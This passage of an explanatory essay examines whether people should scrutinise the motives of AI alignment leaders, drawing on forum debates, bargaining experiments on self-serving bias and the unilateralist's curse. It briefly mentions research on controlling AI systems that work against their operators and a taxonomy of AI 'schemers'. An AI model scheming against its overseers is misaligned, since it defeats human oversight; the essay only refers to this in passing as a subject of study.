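# Whether to scrutinise the motives of people who lead AI alignment organisations

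## The dispute and the people it concerns

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. It became a distinct field in the 2000s, when a few writers and researchers argued that a machine far more capable than its makers could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, if its goals differed from theirs. Several organisations exist to prevent such a catastrophe. Others, including two of the leading AI companies, say this is why they build advanced AI. Both kinds count as alignment organisations in this dispute because their leaders ask for trust on the grounds that they are working to prevent catastrophe.

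Those leaders can sometimes act alone. A director can publish a dangerous finding, or a chief executive can order the training of a more powerful model, and the consequences fall on many people who did not agree to it. Such unilateral action is common in business and science, but with AI the possible harm is much larger, and few outsiders have the access or expertise to check what went into the choice. Some members of the communities around these organisations have therefore argued for scrutinising motives, which means asking what a person wants from a decision rather than whether it was right or how the person reached it. Others fear that the habit would breed suspicion, wear down sincere people and make altruism less attractive.

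### A small world

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. It took shape around 2010, with global poverty as its main early cause, and has since become a large source of money and staff for AI safety. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders, organisations and forum writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. It includes many people from EA and many from outside it. A good number joined through the rationalists, a group that formed around the website LessWrong and whose members try to improve their own reasoning.

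Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has had an outsized role in funding the field. Most of the money it gives away comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it granted OpenAI 30 million dollars, and its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, went on to co-found Anthropic, and he later joined its staff.

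Much of the public argument takes place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers vote posts and comments up or down. Everyone can see the totals, which partly measure a person's status, meaning how much respect and influence they have within the group.

Personal accounts give an idea of how close the ties are. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that his talks about a job with Resolution, a newer alignment organisation, were fairly informal because the three people he spoke to already knew him. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to these forums, describes an older link in his December 2025 post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Citing a press article, he notes that Shane Legg co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind after Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI risk, made an introduction to the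 investor Peter Thiel. One commenter on that post had spent several hours a week with the researchers at Yudkowsky's institute for about a decade.

In a community of this size, the people best able to judge a leader often hope for that leader's money, job offers or good opinion, which makes scrutiny awkward. Their scrutiny is also better informed, because they know things strangers do not, such as who broke a promise and who changed course after learning of an error.

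### The organisations at issue

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest. Yudkowsky and two backers founded it in 2000, under another name, to build a safe "Friendly AI" themselves. A commenter in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* transcribed his reasoning from a video that went online in 2011: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." MIRI later gave up that plan and now campaigns for an international halt. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* presents donors with a range of experiments against the risk of extinction from AI, many of them things nobody else is trying.
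- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman, one of its founders, runs it.
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is one of OpenAI's main rivals. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded it in 2021 as a company with safety at its centre.
- Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies, among other things, how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their operators.
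- Conjecture is a London start-up that Connor Leahy and others founded in 2022 to pursue alignment as a business.

AI alignment organisations differ greatly in power. OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable AI systems in the world, so a self-interested decision by their leaders could affect almost anyone. A small research group mostly risks its donors' money and its staff's time, unless it discovers something dangerous and publishes it.

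### Decision, process and motive

Suppose the director of a small alignment laboratory learns that her team has found a cheap way to strip the safeguards from AI models that anyone can download. Publishing the method would warn the companies that release such models, but it would also give the method to people who want to misuse it. She publishes it two weeks before a large funder is due to decide on her grant.

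Whether the director was right depends on how soon somebody else would have found the method, whether a defence exists, and how much harm a misuser could do in the meantime. An outsider with the right training can weigh these things, and the director's motives do not change the answer.

How she reached the decision is a separate matter, since a careless process sometimes produces a good decision by luck and a careful one can still go wrong. She may have shown the result to someone with the power to stop her, or only to people she employs. She may or may not have given the companies time to prepare a fix. Emails, minutes and dates can settle these points if someone can persuade or compel her to produce them.

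She may have wanted to warn the public, to get the credit before a rival did, or to produce a headline for the funder to read. She may have wanted all three and be unable to say in what proportion. The timing of the grant is suggestive but proves very little, since a grant-funded laboratory nearly always has one pending. Her record would be better evidence, for instance whether she had published or withheld results that embarrassed her funders. This is character evidence, which is past conduct used to predict how someone will act unobserved or under pressure.

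The director's motives matter for two reasons, though they do not settle whether publication was right. First, they will affect her other decisions, some of which no outsider will ever see. Second, critics of the present decision depend on facts that she supplies. If her estimate of the danger is the only one available, and she gains from a low estimate, a sensible reader gives it less weight. She need not be lying, since her estimate could also reflect self-serving bias, the tendency to judge facts or fairness in one's own favour without noticing.

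People in a quarrel move between decision, process and motive within a few sentences. Ngo reports that Resolution offered him a post and then withdrew it, out of concern that his publicly expressed political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers. He argues that the decision was wrong, both ethically and for Resolution's own goals. He then takes it as a sign of how the organisation would behave in later struggles over AI, which is a judgement of character. To him, Resolution seemed to be giving in to vague worries, but he expects that Geoffrey Irving, one of the people he dealt with, would call it an attempt to create a comfortable place to work. A commenter thought Resolution was right to be worried. This is Ngo's account of a quarrel he is party to, but even as he tells it, the events fit either description of Resolution's motive.

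Dai's post of December 2025, by contrast, is severe criticism that hardly touches motive. He criticises MIRI's decision to try to build a Friendly AI, calling the plan a bad one given the evidence available at the time. In the comments he also criticises the process, saying that a small team working fast and in secret could not have had enough qualified outsiders to catch its philosophical errors. He raises motive mainly in a footnote, where he says he could not find out why Yudkowsky had made the introduction to Thiel.

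### The two positions

The commenters in that thread argued over whether MIRI had really held the plan that Dai described, how confident Yudkowsky had been, and whether any alternative was better. They did not directly argue about whether examining leaders' motives is warranted or toxic. The clearest statements of those two positions come from people in separate discussions who were not answering each other.

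Dai argues for scrutiny in *Managing risks while trying to do good*. He observes that people who try to do good seem to have caused more harm than one would naively expect. He accepts two explanations, that power corrupts and that some people use altruism as an excuse to gain power, but thinks they are incomplete. Almost everyone seeks status, altruists included, and "we frequently award social status to people for merely trying to do good", before the consequences are known. A person who wants to appear to do good then has a reason to play down a project's risks, perhaps even in private thought, because admitting them would mean admitting that the project does less good than it seems to. He proposes two mild remedies: altruists should ask themselves and one another which risks they may be overlooking, and organisations should give someone the job of managing risk.

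Dai is harsher in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, where he lists among human failings that people ignore risks they create because acknowledging them is bad for their status. He predicts that trying to make people more effective without correcting such failings would mostly produce more people like the founders of OpenAI and of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 disgraced one of EA's largest donors. This is opinion, and he offers no evidence about what any of those founders wanted. In a forum comment, Dai argued that EA and the public should not treat Altman as a typical, acceptable businessman, since others would learn from the example. He suggested trying to make OpenAI toxic to invest in or do business with, though he also warned against focusing on one company and forgetting the rest. Such a boycott would punish conduct, so it would not require anyone to know Altman's motives.

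Others extend the suspicion to the communities themselves. Ngo thinks that rationalists and effective altruists are "averse to thinking about how their cognition is skewed by incentives", compared with how clearly they think about other subjects, and says he has made this mistake himself. In *Eli's Shortform Feed* on LessWrong, Eli suggests that many people who appear to be steering towards the long-term future use that aim as a cover to avoid accountability. Dai, whose post had partly prompted the remark, replied that he too had meant to include effective altruists and rationalists when he wrote that almost nobody plans over such long horizons. His example of philosophers who give no thought to AI's long-term effects on philosophy concerns only the failure to plan, which is a less serious charge than using the future as a cover.

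A contributor to the discussion of *Unflattering reasons why I'm attracted to EA* argues forcefully for the opposing view, writing that "we don't need pristine motivations." The contributor reasons that evolution could not have produced a species of pure altruists, because they would have lost out to competitors who looked after themselves, so a movement has to work with the motives people have. Members come to EA partly to make friends, find partners, gain status, earn a living or feel good about themselves. If they shame one another for this, the contributor argues, they take away the rewards that keep people doing good, and the movement suffers.

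Dai and the other writer, who was not replying to him, agree on more than their tone suggests. Both hold that altruists want status and that nobody should expect otherwise. Dai infers that a good cause does not guarantee good judgement and that somebody ought to check, while the other writer infers that the wish for status is harmless, even useful, as long as nobody makes it shameful. The defence of mixed motives concerns ordinary members, in whom a little vanity usually does only minor harm at worst. It does not obviously cover a chief executive whose vanity could affect everyone. Dai's proposal that people question each other about neglected risks is also quite different from shaming them for wanting friends.

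Criticism causes friction even when it doesn't question motives. In a comment on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, Dai objected that the piece dwelt on Karnofsky's long misjudgement of advanced AI and left out MIRI's plan, which relied on a small team with perhaps a single philosopher. The retrospective's author thought the point had some merit, but was frustrated that the comment had received the most votes while engaging so little with the post's content.

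### What the disagreement turns on

Evidence could help settle much of this dispute. Dai's argument depends on the claim that status, money or power distorts the decisions of people who mean well. If such rewards do not affect sincere people's judgement, examining motives can catch only frauds, and the case for doing it routinely is weak. However, even well-meaning people will take a step too often when any one of them can take it alone, because the most optimistic of them decides for all. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

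Even if motives do distort leaders' decisions, outsiders must be able to detect the distortion, and almost any conduct can be explained afterwards as a pursuit of status. Critics can say that a director published a result because she wanted credit, or that she withheld it because she wanted to look responsible. Unless some kinds of conduct distinguish a biased leader from an honestly mistaken one, scrutinising motives will spread suspicion without adding knowledge.

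Scrutinising leaders' motives may also do harm, though how much is unknown. The feared harm is a chilling effect, in which people hold back from useful work or speech because they fear being judged. This prediction could prove true of volunteers and junior researchers but false of chief executives, who have more to gain from staying and more ways to defend themselves.

Finally, outside accountability may be a better check. It means that people who do not answer to a leader can demand reasons, inspect evidence and impose consequences. If an independent reviewer could have delayed the director's paper until the companies had a fix, her wish for a headline would hardly have mattered, unless she could have dismissed the reviewer.

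## How self-interest can bend the decisions of people who mean well

Dai's argument for scrutiny is mainly about sincere people, who may overlook a serious danger because communities give them status for trying, before anyone knows the results. In *Managing risks while trying to do good*, he sees no good alternative to giving status this early because, before they have results, altruists need encouragement to carry on and influence to get anything done.

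Until a project's results are known, its reputation depends on what people expect of it. Suppose a new research programme will do 100 units of good if it goes well, but has a one in ten chance of doing 500 units of harm instead. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probability, is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. A founder who mentions only the good outcome appears to run a project worth 100. If she mentions both, she looks less impressive than a rival who kept quiet about the possible harm. If that harm is 1,000 units, the expected value falls to −10 and she ought to stop. Honesty therefore damages her reputation most when the danger is greatest, which is also when Dai expects the distortion to matter most.

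Besides self-questioning and dedicated risk managers, Dai suggests that communities could reward people who take risks seriously and withhold rewards from those who don't. He acknowledges that an organisation can put on a show of managing risk, because outsiders know less than insiders. He would at least take note of obvious failures, such as having no written list of important risks or avoiding questions about them.

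He then lists the risks of his own writing. One is that an idea of his might speed up AI more than it helps safety, in which case he would censor himself or change topic. Another is that he might be the first to raise an idea but pursue it so slowly that he delays progress. He admits that he has no remedy for this second risk beyond thinking about it, which makes his list more credible than one with a solution for every risk.

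The social remedy was harder to apply. Dai drafted an example of someone deflecting a question about risk, then deleted it. He thought the person was probably already pushing for more caution and might have political reasons for staying silent, and he did not want to damage the relationship. A commenter added that few people publicly invite criticism of their own projects, so a project whose founder does so looks unusually risky. Asking friends privately works better, but only for people who have the right friends.

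Another commenter, who had worked on recruiting people to EA, said that recruiters who came to doubt the work left and more optimistic people replaced them. By this account, such turnover can make a group overconfident even if nobody's judgement is distorted.

### Evidence from bargaining

Dai gives no data to show that wanting status leads people to misjudge risks. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people stood to gain money or marks. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students bargain in pairs over a mock lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They assigned the sides at random and gave both students the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If a pair failed to settle, they had to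 accept the award of a judge who had read the same file. The outcome counted towards the students' grades.

Before bargaining, the students guessed what the judge had awarded. A close guess earned them a reward, so they had a reason to be accurate. The judge had awarded $30,560. Among the 26 pairs who received no further instruction, plaintiffs guessed on average about $21,800 more than defendants, and nine pairs failed to settle. The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between their guesses was about $4,700, only one pair failed to settle, and their legal costs were half as high.

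Warnings were much less effective. In the researchers' earlier work, simply telling participants about the bias reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

The bias also affects judgements of fairness. In an older study that Babcock and colleagues summarise, one person was paid 25 dollars for seven hours' work and another worked ten hours. People who believed they had worked the ten hours thought they deserved about 35 dollars, while people who had worked the seven thought the other worker deserved about 30. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), participants bargained under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides. The more each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured that side, the longer the strikes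 lasted.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute self-serving bias to people evaluating information selectively. They report it among students and among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The evidence from unions and school boards is harder to interpret, since a union may bargain by overstating what it considers fair.

Replication has weakened the case somewhat. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated an earlier version of the lawsuit experiment in which some participants learned their side before reading the file and others afterwards. If people read selectively, those who know their side first should find it harder to agree. They did settle less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well competing hypotheses explain the data,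 leaned towards no effect.

Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication a success, because the effect went in the same direction as in the original and the self-serving weighing of legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements. That verdict is generous, since their results leave the size of the effect in doubt and they did not retest the remedy of listing weaknesses. The evidence for that remedy therefore comes from one experiment with 49 pairs of students.

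These experiments make one step of Dai's argument plausible. People who are trying to be accurate, and have a reason to be, can misjudge evidence in their own favour within an hour of being randomly assigned a role. An alignment leader may have held her role for years and built her friendships and income around it, which could make the bias stronger. But the students were playing for themselves and didn't claim to be altruistic, and nobody measured whether wanting status affects people the way wanting money does. If the remedy also works for founders, a founder would do better to write down how her project could cause harm than to resolve to be objective.

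The participants in these experiments also held no power over one another, so the results do not show whether power makes people worse or only frees them to act on the values they already had. A board choosing a chief executive can rely mostly on picking the right person if power only amplifies existing values, but it has to keep checking that person's conduct if power can make a good choice go bad. Ngo leans towards the view that power makes people worse in *What Just Happened*, where he writes that he knows of no community of similar size that could avoid the corrupting effects of so much power. This is the impression of someone who worked in the field, and he does not separate the effects of power from the kind of people who seek it.

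### Wanting good done and wanting to do it

A person who cares little for money or fame may still want to be the one who helps. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) contrast this wish with benevolence in *On the desire to make a difference*. A purely benevolent person prefers whatever makes the world better, while a person with "difference-making preferences" prefers whatever makes her own contribution larger. Both motives usually lead to the same action, so they are easy to confuse. MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had described the movement in 2015 as an attempt to make the most difference one can.

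In the simplest example, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child in danger of drowning in a pond, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer. In another example, Jon can join the rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is mild, he will save two people and one will die. If it is severe, he will save six and fourteen will die. Jon hopes it is severe. His hope does no damage, since he can't affect the landslide, but it is hard to call that hope concern for the victims.

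Uncertainty makes such preferences more harmful. Imagine that the toss of a fair coin will decide how good the world is, and that a donor can do nothing or fund one of two projects:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Donor funds project A | 20 | 10 |
| Donor funds project B | 10 | 21 |

Project B is better for the world, because both projects give an even chance of 10, but the other result is 21 with B and 20 with A. The donor's own contribution, however, is 10 with A whichever way the coin falls, while with B it is nothing on heads and 21 on tails. If she dislikes the thought of achieving nothing, she may fund A, the worse project, to be sure of making a difference.

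Several such donors can do worse together than any of them intends. Suppose two people each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equal to a tenth of a life, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked, so that if both people choose them, exactly one will succeed, and together they will save four lives for certain. But each wants to avoid being the one who saved nobody, so both choose the safe project, for a net total of 3.8 lives.

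Greaves and colleagues allow that wanting to make a difference may help to give a life meaning, and they do not claim that it is always wrong. They do not discuss AI companies, but their distinction between benevolence and wanting to make a difference oneself is still useful when a founder says that she must build a dangerous technology because others would build it less carefully. If she is benevolent, she should be glad to hand over to an equally careful and more capable rival, but if she wants to be the one who makes the difference, she would find a reason not to.

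### How good arguments become excuses

In his August 2026 retrospective, Ngo tries to explain how a field that set out to make AI safer came to speed up AI development. He does not think alignment researchers are worse people than others. He writes in *What Just Happened* that they consider their impact on the world more earnestly than any other community of their size, and he criticises them partly because he expects them to be able to learn.

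His explanation starts with the habit of judging a project by the difference it makes. A researcher who judges a job this way must compare the world in which she takes it with the world in which she doesn't, and she will see only one of them. Many stories about the other are plausible, so if she already wants the job, she can usually find one in which taking it helps.

Ngo's main example is the argument about overhangs. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could let AI advance suddenly once somebody learned to exploit it. Some safety researchers argued that faster progress now would use up the stock and make later progress slower and less dangerous. Ngo replies that work done earlier normally leaves time for more work later, so the argument holds only if something else will limit progress. Yet people in the field defended speeding up investment, algorithmic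 progress and public awareness of what AI can do, each time assuming that some other limit would hold. Each argument could look reasonable alone, but together they left almost nothing to slow AI down.

Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, made several of these arguments. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT. In this method, people rate an AI model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Christiano has since defended the work, saying that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. Ngo finds this unconvincing, because OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a model over a hundred times larger that was trained on examples. That result counts against Christiano's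 estimate of the method's importance, but it does not show that self-interest produced the estimate.

Ngo calls a related pattern "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone decides that a bad outcome is inevitable, concludes that contributing to it will hardly matter, and so becomes one of its main causes. Ngo's central example is an email in which Altman proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk, who co-founded it with him. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do so first.

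Another of Ngo's examples is Open Philanthropy's grant of 30 million dollars to OpenAI. Donors had pledged a billion dollars, so the grant looked like only 3 per cent of the total. Ngo cites a press report that OpenAI received only 133 million dollars in donations, which would make Open Philanthropy's share more than a fifth. The grantmakers may not have known that the other pledges would fall short, so this could be an honest miscalculation. It still shows how badly a person can underestimate her influence by assuming that everyone else will act whatever she does.

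Ngo recommends treating arguments of this sort like a fund manager's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. He also advises people to choose as though they were deciding for many others, because colleagues will copy them or reason in the same way. When a decision is complicated, he says they should state in advance which beliefs it depends on, and admit it if events prove those beliefs wrong. Colleagues can then check the stated beliefs without having to guess at motives.

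### Deceiving oneself and deceiving others

Ngo treats Altman's email as a mistake made under the influence of strong instincts about power. One reader of the retrospective disagreed and thought Altman had simply seen a chance to gain power and taken it, though the email fits both accounts.

Another reader asked Ngo how far the prominent people he describes had consciously sought power. The reader suggested that, either way, the community should get better at choosing whom to trust and scrutinise its leading figures more. If they had not sought power consciously, the community should also encourage much more self-reflection.

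Ngo places people on a spectrum from fully sincere to fully scheming, which he adapts from AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra's sorting of possible AI systems into saints, sycophants and schemers. In his account, human sycophancy mostly means avoiding criticism of the powerful, and even the thought that they might be acting in bad faith. He includes himself, and says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once voted strongly against a forum post about criticism of AI companies, and thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI.

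Confessions like these are unusually good evidence that self-interest can sway the decisions of sincere people, since Ngo gains little by making them. But they are one man's memories, and people can be wrong about their own past motives even when the story is unflattering. Ngo also has a stake in the argument, because he now works in agent foundations, a more theoretical branch of alignment research that his retrospective favours. He acknowledges that readers could hold this against him.

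In *What Just Happened*, Ngo makes a much more serious allegation about Altman, accusing him of lying about his motives. Ngo recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that improving algorithms quickly would help to relieve an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power, and concluded that the earlier argument had been insincere. But Altman could have changed his mind, or he could have genuinely believed the argument and never examined it because it suited him.

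Self-deception and deliberate deception call for different remedies. A leader who is fooling himself wants an accurate answer but can't reach it unaided. Listing weaknesses may help him, and so may a second estimate from a colleague who gains nothing either way. He has no reason to resist these checks, because as far as he knows he has nothing to hide. A leader who is deliberately misleading others already knows the risks, and can produce a reassuring list of weaknesses if colleagues ask for one. His colleagues need documents and witnesses that he doesn't control, and someone able to remove him.

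If critics call a self-deceived leader a liar, he can honestly deny it and may stop listening to them. But if they treat a liar as merely biased, they give him time and a respectable excuse. Critics who can't tell which kind of leader they are dealing with should therefore prefer checks that work in both cases, such as an independent estimate of the risk from someone with access to the evidence.

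### Whether firm rules help

Some readers of the retrospective discussed whether people should rely less on weighing consequences and more on rules that hold regardless of them. For instance, a rule against deception might stop a leader who had persuaded himself that misleading the public would save lives.

One reader doubted that rules would be much harder to bend, since people can choose the rules that suit them or interpret rules in convenient ways. Members of a group may all praise integrity, while some take it to mean never lying and others never leaving a false impression. They also disagree about whether any rule forbids making AI more capable.

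Another reader answered that rules become hard to change once a community has formed around them, because anyone who drops one has to do so in front of everyone else. Someone who weighs consequences instead can decide that she now needs to join an AI company or speed up chip production, and present the decision as a response to new evidence. The evidence does keep changing, so neither she nor her friends can easily tell whether it was the reason for her decision.

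Rules have a mixed historical record, and a community can hold firmly to a bad one. Jeremy Bentham judged actions by their consequences, and one commenter pointed out that many of his opponents defended policies that people now consider evil.

The second reader is right about rules that are precisely worded and adopted before the temptation arises. The rule "We will give companies 90 days' warning before publishing an attack" would have restrained the laboratory director who found a way to strip the safeguards from AI models, and outsiders could have checked whether she followed it. "We will act with integrity" would have been too vague to restrain her. But the 90-day rule would also have kept her silent if criminals were already using the method and the public needed to know.

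### Explanations without bias

Dai's critics object that "status" explains too much. One complained in a forum discussion that writers on LessWrong use the word to explain anything and seldom define it. Believers in the theory count talking about status as evidence that people care about it, and they count silence as evidence too, because admitting an interest in status would lower a person's status. The theory is therefore compatible with whatever people do, so it can't predict what they will do.

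Dai conceded that the subject was not well studied and said he wanted it to be. He kept the idea because he found it hard to explain otherwise why people abandon their values for no apparent intellectual reason, or why whole communities become extreme. Another participant thought both had ordinary explanations, because people have competing desires and are not perfectly rational, and groups become more extreme when their moderate members leave.

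The objection works against using "status" to explain a single act after the event. Dai's argument about risk is narrower and could turn out to be false. It implies that people will underestimate dangers that would embarrass them more than they underestimate equally serious dangers in other people's projects. A former analyst at GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to EA, once similarly predicted that effective altruists would overrate the kinds of work they were good at. Researchers could test both claims by having people rate their own and others' projects and comparing the ratings with those of people who have no stake. The lawsuit experiments made much the same comparison between plaintiffs and defendants.

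Another objection is that events can go badly even when everyone judges well. One commenter on the retrospective argued that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, and that any warning about powerful AI was bound to inspire some people to build it. If so, alignment researchers may not have had a better option.

Ngo thinks that people made bad choices partly because they underestimated their influence. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that they may really have had too little. If a company's safety-minded staff make up 5 per cent of the workforce and need half of it to win a dispute, they will lose however clearly they think. Restraint by the leading companies might also have achieved little, because rivals were close behind. In July 2024 a model that Meta gave away was one point behind Anthropic's best on an index of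 AI capabilities.

Both replies show that a bad outcome is poor evidence of bad judgement, but they do not clear anyone. A leader who would profit from building AI has a reason to find "somebody else would have done it" persuasive, whether or not it is true. Better evidence is whether people kept to their own arguments when those became inconvenient, and Ngo believes he has found a case where they did not. He recalls safety researchers at DeepMind saying that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than the company's focus, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Alignment researchers at all three leading companies then built larger language models and applied reinforcement learning to them. In *What Just Happened* he calls this significant evidence of insincerity, though he allows that the original argument may have been reasonable at the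 time. But DeepMind had been using reinforcement learning to train agents in virtual worlds, and a researcher could consistently have feared that while thinking it safe to adjust a language model with human ratings.

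## Why acting alone raises the stakes

When several people can each take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and shows that honest errors of judgement are enough to cause it, so a harmful step can go ahead even if none of those people is biased, greedy or careless.

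In 1939, for example, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. Other scientists were doing similar experiments and may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by one account started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Nothing in this account suggests that he had a selfish motive.

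### A worked example

Suppose a step has a true value V, positive if it does more good than harm. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is smaller than x. One actor leaves a harmful step alone with probability F(−V), and all N leave it alone with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N.

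Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only if her error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, the chance that all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 0.42, so at least one takes the harmful step 58 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that everyone who could take the step would gain money or status from it, and that this raises every estimate by 0.5. A further error of +0.5 would then be enough to lead an actor to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues' model does not include this bias, which is added here as an illustration, and the bargaining experiments on self-serving bias do not show how large it would be.

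| Actors able to take the step | Chance that someone does, no bias | Chance with a shared bias of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 52% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 20 | 97% | over 99% |

Bias nearly doubles the risk when only one actor can take the step, but it hardly matters when twenty can, because somebody will almost certainly take it anyway. Bias also matters more, in proportion, as the step gets worse. If the true value is −3, bias raises the chance that one of five actors goes ahead from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent. On these assumptions, a leader's motives deserve most attention when very few people could take the same step and the possible harm is very large.

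The figures also depend on the errors being independent. If all five actors made the same error, they would behave like one actor and the unbiased risk would drop back to 16 per cent. People in AI safety read the same forums and learn from the same teachers, so the true figure for five of them is probably between 16 and 58 per cent.

The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. When a project needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic person can block it, so good projects fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that take effect only if every signatory ratifies them. An international halt to AI development could face the same problem if it needed the consent of every major power.

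### What to do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's excess of action. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This can fail because the actors don't know who the others are, or because the information is itself dangerous, as with the laboratory director's method for stripping safeguards from AI models. Well-informed people may also still disagree.

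An actor who can't consult anyone can still correct her own estimate. The winner of an auction often pays too much, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who overrated the prize most, and sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less. Likewise, an actor can ask what the step is probably worth if everyone else who considered it decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which possible steps are worth nothing on average, and both their values and the actors' errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

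If four actors follow this cautious rule, the chance that one of them takes the harmful step in the example falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. A good step with a value of +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time, since any of the four can take it. But the calculation requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are and how reliable their judgements are, which people seldom know.

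The remaining option is for actors to keep their own opinions but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the risk to that of a single actor. More practically, actors can obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or follow the result they would expect from one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

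Voting works very well against independent errors. In the example, a majority of the five actors would favour the harmful step only 3 per cent of the time. But with the shared bias of +0.5, a majority would favour it 17 per cent of the time, slightly worse than letting one unbiased person decide alone. Consultation among people who all stand to gain therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved.

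Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to take the step may be skewed, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. A vote among the heads of AI companies would have this flaw, since it would leave out everyone who chose not to start an AI company because the work seemed too dangerous.

### Whether acting alone is usually bad

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, which is awkward for their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

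*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique from the rationalist community, says that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support conformity. They concede only that the overall effect is unclear. They suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that they benefited from a push towards independence. Both suggestions are hard to test. History is also a poor guide to the largest risks, because humanity has survived every unilateral act so far, so the record can't contain the kind of mistake that alignment researchers fear most.

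Like Ellsberg, an employee who reveals a danger inside an AI company acts alone, and a leader could quote the principle of conformity to keep her quiet. Bostrom and colleagues address cases like Ellsberg's by widening the imagined vote to include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted him to publish.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often limit the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials should catch any dangers. Most entrepreneurs are too optimistic about their companies, yet society gains from letting them try.

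Armstrong expects the curse to do real damage in areas where society has not built such protections: rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fit all three categories. He writes that when scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them were criticised, they relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with closely aligned priorities. They also defended their own field, which he considers natural in a competitive profession. He thinks the problem was that they used safety procedures designed for ordinary research, and that replacing the scientists with less ambitious ones would not have fixed it.

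### What MIRI planned to do

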